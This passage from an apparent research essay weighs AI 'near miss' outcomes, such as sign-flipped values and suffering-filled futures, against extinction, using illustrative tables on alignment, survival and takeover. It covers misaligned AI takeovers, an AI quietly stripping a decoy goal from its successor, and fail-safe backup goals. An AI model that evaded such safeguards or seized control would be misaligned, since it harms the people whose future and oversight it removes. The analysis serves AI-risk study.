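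*L* could be much higher than 1 for a classical utilitarian if suffering is easier to produce than happiness. A participant in the 2017 discussion argued that pain alone is enough for a terrible future, while a good one needs more than pleasure. If the same energy could produce 100 times as much agony as flourishing, an AI that maximised agony would have an *L* of about 100. Carl Shulman, whose argument Sotala and Gloor summarise, assumes instead that optimised pleasure and optimised suffering take the same resources to produce. A slight bias towards kindness would then be enough for happiness to outweigh suffering. The participant who doubted the million-to-one ratio thought there was more than a 25% chance that good things can be made as efficiently as bad ones.

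*L* can also be negative. Many people would consider a comfortable life under a misaligned AI, with no say in their future, better than extinction. If that outcome is worth 0.3, then *L* is −0.3, and near misses add to the value of survival however common they are. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of autonomy is as bad as extinction would put *L* at about zero.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further and argues that total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, does not favor AIs that share human preferences. On its account, the value of unaligned AIs depends on whether they would be conscious or create conscious minds, and the post finds considerations on both sides. If such minds existed and were happy, even a wide miss that killed everyone might be worth more than 0.

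| Moral view | *L* (illustrative) | Near-miss share above which they outweigh the good |
|---|---|---|
| A comfortable life without power is good | −0.3 | None |
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 1 | 50% |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | 100 | About 1% |
| No happiness can outweigh torture | Unlimited | 0% |

(The second and third rows assume equally large populations and equally intense feelings. The last assumes that near misses involve torture.)

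Evidence about how people judge their own lives helps a little. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients said that incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death, but the patients were mostly imagining these conditions. In another study, people in the slums of Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, although people can be satisfied with their lives and still suffer often. Outsiders may therefore overestimate *L* for a future of ordinary hardship, but neither study is much evidence about SignFlip.

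Another objection in the 2017 discussion was that most creatures want to go on living even at the risk of extreme pain. People who give priority to suffering tend to dismiss this preference as a product of evolution, which would favour it however unpleasant life was. But evolution also produced our horror of intense suffering, so the same argument would undermine their own view.

People who are unsure which moral view is right could average *L* across views, but the result depends on which outcome they use as the unit. Suppose you give equal weight to a view on which a near miss is a million times as bad as extinction and a view on which they are equally bad. Averaging these ratios makes the near miss about 500,000 times as bad. If you instead measure how bad extinction is relative to a near miss, the ratios are a millionth and 1, and their average of about a half makes the near miss only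 about twice as bad. A participant in the *S-risks* discussion warned against averaging ratios for this reason, and thought that taking moral uncertainty seriously tends to lead away from "fanatical" conclusions.

### Should a tiny probability decide the matter?

If *L* has no limit, a near miss with a probability of one in a trillion can outweigh everything else. Imagining worse and worse outcomes is much easier than finding evidence that each is correspondingly unlikely. Many people conclude that tiny probabilities of enormous harms shouldn't settle what we think about the future.

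This objection applies to SignFlip and to the example in which one surviving world in 20,000 determined the answer. It doesn't apply to a 5% share of near misses with an *L* of 20, because 5% isn't a tiny probability.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* defends calculations with small probabilities. It accepts that we should correct them for bias and for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme estimates to turn out less extreme, but argues against discarding them altogether. It suggests that people who do so mostly want to avoid a weird conclusion. Nobody raises the same objection to political campaigning, even though a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 10,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result.

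Tomasik's one in a million is within that range, so his calculation can't be wrong just because the probability is small. But the volunteer's odds come from vote totals and the number of campaigners. There is no similar record for sign flips in superhuman AI, and a guess of one in a thousand would be about as hard to refute as one in a billion. A volunteer also knows which candidate the work helps, while in Tomasik's calculation, concern for suffering could do good or harm depending on whether *p* is above or below a number he chose as an illustration.

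Correcting the estimate may not be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that *L* is a million, and you think the argument has a 1% chance of being right and that *L* is 1 if the argument is wrong. The average is then about 10,000, still far above 19. To get below 19, you would have to give the argument less than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of being right.

Ignoring every outcome below some fixed probability doesn't work well either, since the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If a 1% risk is divided into a thousand equally likely versions, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Someone who ignored everything less likely than 1 in 10,000 would ignore the whole 1% risk.

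A better response to SignFlip is to treat it as a specific engineering fault. Its probability depends on what values designers write into an AI and how they check those values, so they can partly control it, unlike the chance of swinging an election.

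## What does the argument change about what to work on?

An organisation that wanted survivors to have aligned AI might try to raise P(A | S), the probability of alignment given survival. It could do this by making alignment more likely, but also by making misaligned AI deadlier, since P(A | S) reaches 100% if every misaligned AI kills everyone.

Conversely, work that saves lives can lower P(A | S). Suppose the prior for alignment is 0.3, and researchers find a way to make misaligned AIs spare people much more often, raising *s* from 0.02 to 0.5. Humanity's chance of survival rises from 31% to 65%, but P(A | S) falls from 96% to 46%. Alignment is as likely as before, but people now survive in 34 more worlds out of every 100, all of them with misaligned AI. (The numbers in this section's calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

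Whether this is an improvement depends on what life is like in those 34 worlds. If extinction is worth 0, a future with aligned AI is worth +1, and those 34 worlds are worth *u* on average, expected value changes by about 0.34*u*. This is a gain if people there have lives worth living and a loss if they are miserable enough. P(A | S) falls by the same amount in both cases, so it is a poor goal, though it is useful for forecasting.

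### Tomasik's curve

Work that makes alignment more likely can also make near misses more likely. Writing on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares this risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises from zero as the tax rate increases, peaks, and then falls. If nobody does alignment research, the result is something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk of a near miss is close to zero because nobody aimed at human values. If the research succeeds completely, there is no near miss either, so the risk is highest somewhere in between.

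The table shows two steps of an imaginary research programme. People survive every near miss and no wide miss. The last column is based on the assumption that a near miss is as much worse than extinction as alignment is better than extinction (*L* = 1).

| | Alignment | Near miss | Wide miss | Aligned share of surviving worlds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.15 |
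| After the first step | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 59% | 0.07 |
| After the second step | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 83% | 0.40 |

The first step makes alignment slightly more likely and triples the chance of a near miss. The gain from alignment is 0.02 and the loss from near misses is 0.10*L, so the step helps only if *L* is below 0.2. The second step makes alignment much more likely and near misses less likely, so it helps however bad near misses are. Together, the two steps help if *L* is below 6. Someone who puts *L* at 1 should therefore support the programme if it will probably complete the second step, and oppose it if it will probably stop after the first.

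Tomasik doesn't say which side of the peak we are on. He also points out that many value systems have a lot to gain from alignment, because nobody would otherwise optimise the future for things like happiness.

People sometimes produce near misses too. Tomasik describes how a Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals has become a business, in which hunters trap birds, customers pay to release them, and hunters trap them again. Nobody would catch birds to sell their release if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik assumes that concern for animals today prevents more suffering than it causes, but thinks this might not hold for a powerful AI.

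Tomasik thinks someone worried about near misses has better options than doing either more or less of the usual alignment research, such as working specifically on avoiding near misses. If a project raised the probability of alignment from 0.20 to 0.22 and left the probability of a near miss at 0.05, it would help for any value of *L*.

### Which extinctions would the work prevent?

P(A | S) is also the wrong probability to use when deciding whether to work on preventing extinction. It averages over all the worlds where people survive, but such work only makes a difference in worlds where people would otherwise have died.

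Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.02, so that 96% of surviving worlds have aligned AI. The worlds that a particular project saves can be much less likely to have it. If a project stops a pandemic before anyone has built very powerful AI, the worlds it saves still have to face AI. If somebody later builds it in all of them, about 30% will end up with aligned AI, and people will die out in most of the rest. A project that gets misaligned AIs to spare people saves only worlds with misaligned AI.

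Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives another reason to expect rescued worlds to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and, if it avoids one, would achieve 19% of the value of the best feasible future. A badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve only 1%. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the probability that we live in the badly run world rises from 50% to 95%. The expected value of the future we saved then falls from 10% to 1.9%.

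Forethought also considers an opposing argument. If computers can in principle do far more with the same hardware than they do now, AI will become dangerous faster, but the future it makes possible will also be more valuable, so the worlds at greatest risk might be the ones most worth saving. Forethought finds the first argument stronger but calls the question debatable.

### Improving the future if people survive

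*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) divides work on the long-term future into *Surviving* (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) and *Flourishing* (improving the future if we avoid them). The value of the future is roughly the chance of Surviving multiplied by its value given Surviving.

In MacAskill's main example, the chance of Surviving is 80%, and a future in which we survive is on average 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of Surviving, which would increase expected value by 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would increase it by 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*,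 MacAskill said that the 20% risk was illustrative and that his own estimate was a little lower.

The ratio depends heavily on these inputs. Forethought gets 1.9 with a 65% chance of Surviving and futures that are half as good as possible, and 9,801 with a 99% chance and futures that are 1% as good as possible. The ratio also compares the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill regards tractability as the best argument against his view. A company can stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research on its own, while rules about the rights of digital minds or the use of space may need international agreement. Forethought adds that some people may oppose such rules out of self-interest, and that new research fields might take years to produce results, and superintelligence may exist by then.

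But far fewer people work on Flourishing, and Forethought expects it to remain neglected. Most people don't want to die, so they will probably demand more protection as the dangers become obvious. The US government values a life at roughly $10 million in its calculations. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them, but hardly anyone would pay much to improve how people use distant galaxies.

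MacAskill's definition of Surviving excludes permanent disempowerment, so getting a misaligned AI to spare people but leave them powerless wouldn't count as progress on Surviving. Preventing futures full of suffering counts as work on Flourishing. Forethought also assumes in its calculation that the average future given Surviving is better than nothing. Someone who thinks terrible near misses are common would reject that assumption, and if it's false, raising the chance of Surviving does harm. But that person would have even more reason than MacAskill to improve the futures in which people survive.

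### When a conditional probability is a reasonable goal

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché makes a different case for working on the quality of the future. He distinguishes the probability that humanity creates an aligned spacefaring civilisation from the probability that such a civilisation is aligned, given that humanity creates one. Preventing a nuclear war that would wipe people out raises the first but not necessarily the second. People who care most about the far future usually try to raise the first. Riché argues that they should switch to the second if other civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources that ours would have used, and would do about as much good with them as ours would.

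In the table, an aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. The last column assumes that if humanity doesn't create a spacefaring civilisation, an alien one takes its place and is worth 0.4 on average, the same as humanity's would be at the start.

| | Aligned | Misaligned | No civilisation | Value without aliens | Value with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
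| Extinction becomes less likely | 32% | 48% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Misaligned AI spreads less often | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Alignment succeeds more often | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If there are no aliens, preventing extinction is valuable and stopping a misaligned AI from spreading achieves nothing. If aliens would do as well as we would, it's the other way round. Riché therefore suggests that developers could give early AI systems a desire not to colonise space, and remove it later if the systems let people correct them. More successful alignment helps in both cases.

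Riché's goal is also a conditional probability, but making AI deadlier doesn't raise it. His condition is that a civilisation descended from humanity spreads through space, which can happen even if no people are alive. A paperclip maximiser that colonises the galaxy meets the condition whether it kills everyone or spares them, so the probability is the same either way. A conditional probability is a reasonable goal here because, on his hypotheses, the worlds it leaves out are about as valuable as the ones it includes, whereas P(A | S) leaves out the worlds where everybody has died.

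The argument depends mostly on the two hypotheses, and neither is well established. Forethought thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Riché says the second hypothesis could fail if we know enough about humans to predict that we would do better or worse than others, or if we care only about our own particular values and succeed in giving them to AI. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* argues that people shouldn't "just destroy ourselves and hope aliens end up colonizing our future light cone". Riché doesn't recommend that either. He thinks there is still a case for preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics for the sake of people in the near future, and in a later comment he called releasing a misaligned AI "strongly negative".

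### Making failure less harmful

Work on Tomasik's curve and on Flourishing mostly tries to make success more likely or more valuable. Gloor proposes *fail-safe* measures, which would reduce the suffering an AI caused if people failed to control it. He argues that avoiding a few of the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving a utopia, which would require the right developers to choose good values, describe them correctly and get an AI to adopt them. People with very different moral views could also support this work, since few want vast amounts of suffering.

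He proposes that researchers deal first with the errors that would cause the worst near misses, so that later progress towards alignment is less likely to make things worse. He also proposes a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Suppose backup goals caught two thirds of the near misses after the first step of our imaginary programme, and the outcomes in those cases were no better or worse than extinction. The probability of a near miss would fall back to 0.05, and the first step would help whatever the value of *L*. The hard part is choosing checks that people with different values can agree on and making sure the backup starts when it should.

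A modest goal can still be dangerous, though. By Gloor's own argument, an AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip might cause more suffering than one whose goal was to make as many as possible. The first AI could use whole galaxies for simulations and other projects that might contain suffering minds, while the maximiser would use those resources to make paperclips. A backup goal would therefore have to limit what the AI did with its spare resources.

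Gloor's organisation first focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. He later thought this question might matter less, because the field is so broad that people can choose the parts that help. That also seems a good response to Tomasik's curve, since someone who doesn't know which side of the peak we are on can still work on backup goals.

More recent proposals apply similar ideas to misaligned AI. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests nudging such systems towards better dispositions in case they end up in power. *Plan B*, a talk about training language models to fail less severely, mentions the Center on Long-Term Risk's interest in preventing spiteful and sadistic goals. If these projects made AIs kinder to people, they would raise *s* and lower P(A | S), as in this section's opening example.

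### Keeping away from the worst designs

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, recommends avoiding designs that are only a small error away from an outcome worse than extinction. An AI that contains a complete description *V* of human values is close to such an outcome. The sign of *V* might flip, as in Tomasik's SignFlip, so that the AI pursues what *V* ranks lowest. Another agent might also try to extort the AI, and the most effective threat would be to bring about that same outcome.

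An obvious remedy is to add a decoy. Developers could tell the AI that the worst possible event, worse than any torture, is for someone to write a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with harmless paper. But a capable AI might realise that nobody would bother to write the number if it weren't a decoy, and so remove the decoy when it designed its successor. As a possible repair, Yudkowsky suggests choosing a harmless event that would probably happen at least once anyway, and making it matter just enough for the AI to spend a little effort on preventing it.

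Yudkowsky would prefer that early systems not represent complete human values. Such a system would do limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it on examples, they could give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse than death. The AI wouldn't contain the information to find the worst outcomes, even if the sign of its objective flipped. Yudkowsky accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. But fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so he thinks developers can stay further away from them.

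Readers raised two objections. The first is that an AI that treats death and torture as equally bad would have no preference if it had to choose between them, and wouldn't help a severely ill person begging to die. The second is that it may be impossible to teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, since both involve comparing one situation with another.

This approach could also reduce the chance of complete success. Suppose that leaving out most human values lowers the probability of alignment from 0.22 to 0.18 and of a near miss from 0.15 to 0.03, starting from the table's figures after the first step. The aligned share of surviving worlds rises from 59% to 86%, but the chance of survival falls from 37% to 21%. Leaving those values out is then worthwhile only if *L* is above one third. The approach would look better if the limited systems stayed under human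 control and helped people build a safer successor, as Yudkowsky intends. It also conflicts with MacAskill's suggestion to give advanced AI good, reflective values as well as making it correctable. Developers could perhaps do both by starting with limited systems and adding richer values once they were confident that errors wouldn't be disastrous.

### Does it matter whether a takeover would kill everyone?

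Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreement about how many people an AI takeover would kill should change few decisions. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he writes that on typical worldviews it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover kills 25% of people on average or 90%, or whether it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Even if people survived, they would have lost control, and the future would probably be much worse than it could have been.

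As we saw, the chance of extinction after a takeover can change P(A | S) a lot. The next table shows how much the same chance changes the loss from a takeover, compared with a future worth 1.

| Value of a takeover that people survive | Loss if 10% cause extinction | Loss if 90% cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (most of the future's value is gone) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 (a comfortable life without power is worth a lot) | 0.73 | 0.97 |
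| −1 (survivors live in a terrible near miss) | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The first row is close to the view of someone who cares mostly about what happens to distant galaxies, and it supports Greenblatt. In the second row, preventing a takeover becomes about a third more valuable if extinction is the likely result. That could reorder some priorities, but it is unlikely to make a very important problem minor.

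For someone with the view in the third row, preventing a takeover matters more if the AI would usually let people live. They should also be wary of work that only makes misaligned AI more likely to spare people. But people who prioritize reducing suffering may not care much about either column, since an AI could create suffering minds whether or not humans survived.

The number of people a takeover would kill matters most to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Suppose they could either reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point or fund pandemic prevention that would save 0.5% of everyone alive, on average. They should choose pandemic prevention if a takeover would kill 25% of people, since reducing the risk would then save only 0.25% on average, but they should reduce takeover risk if it would kill 90%, since that would save 0.9%. They might also support work that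 can't stop a takeover but makes it less deadly. Greenblatt notes that some measures could prevent deaths from failed takeover attempts, or from rogue AIs that would benefit from a pandemic, even if AI eventually took over.
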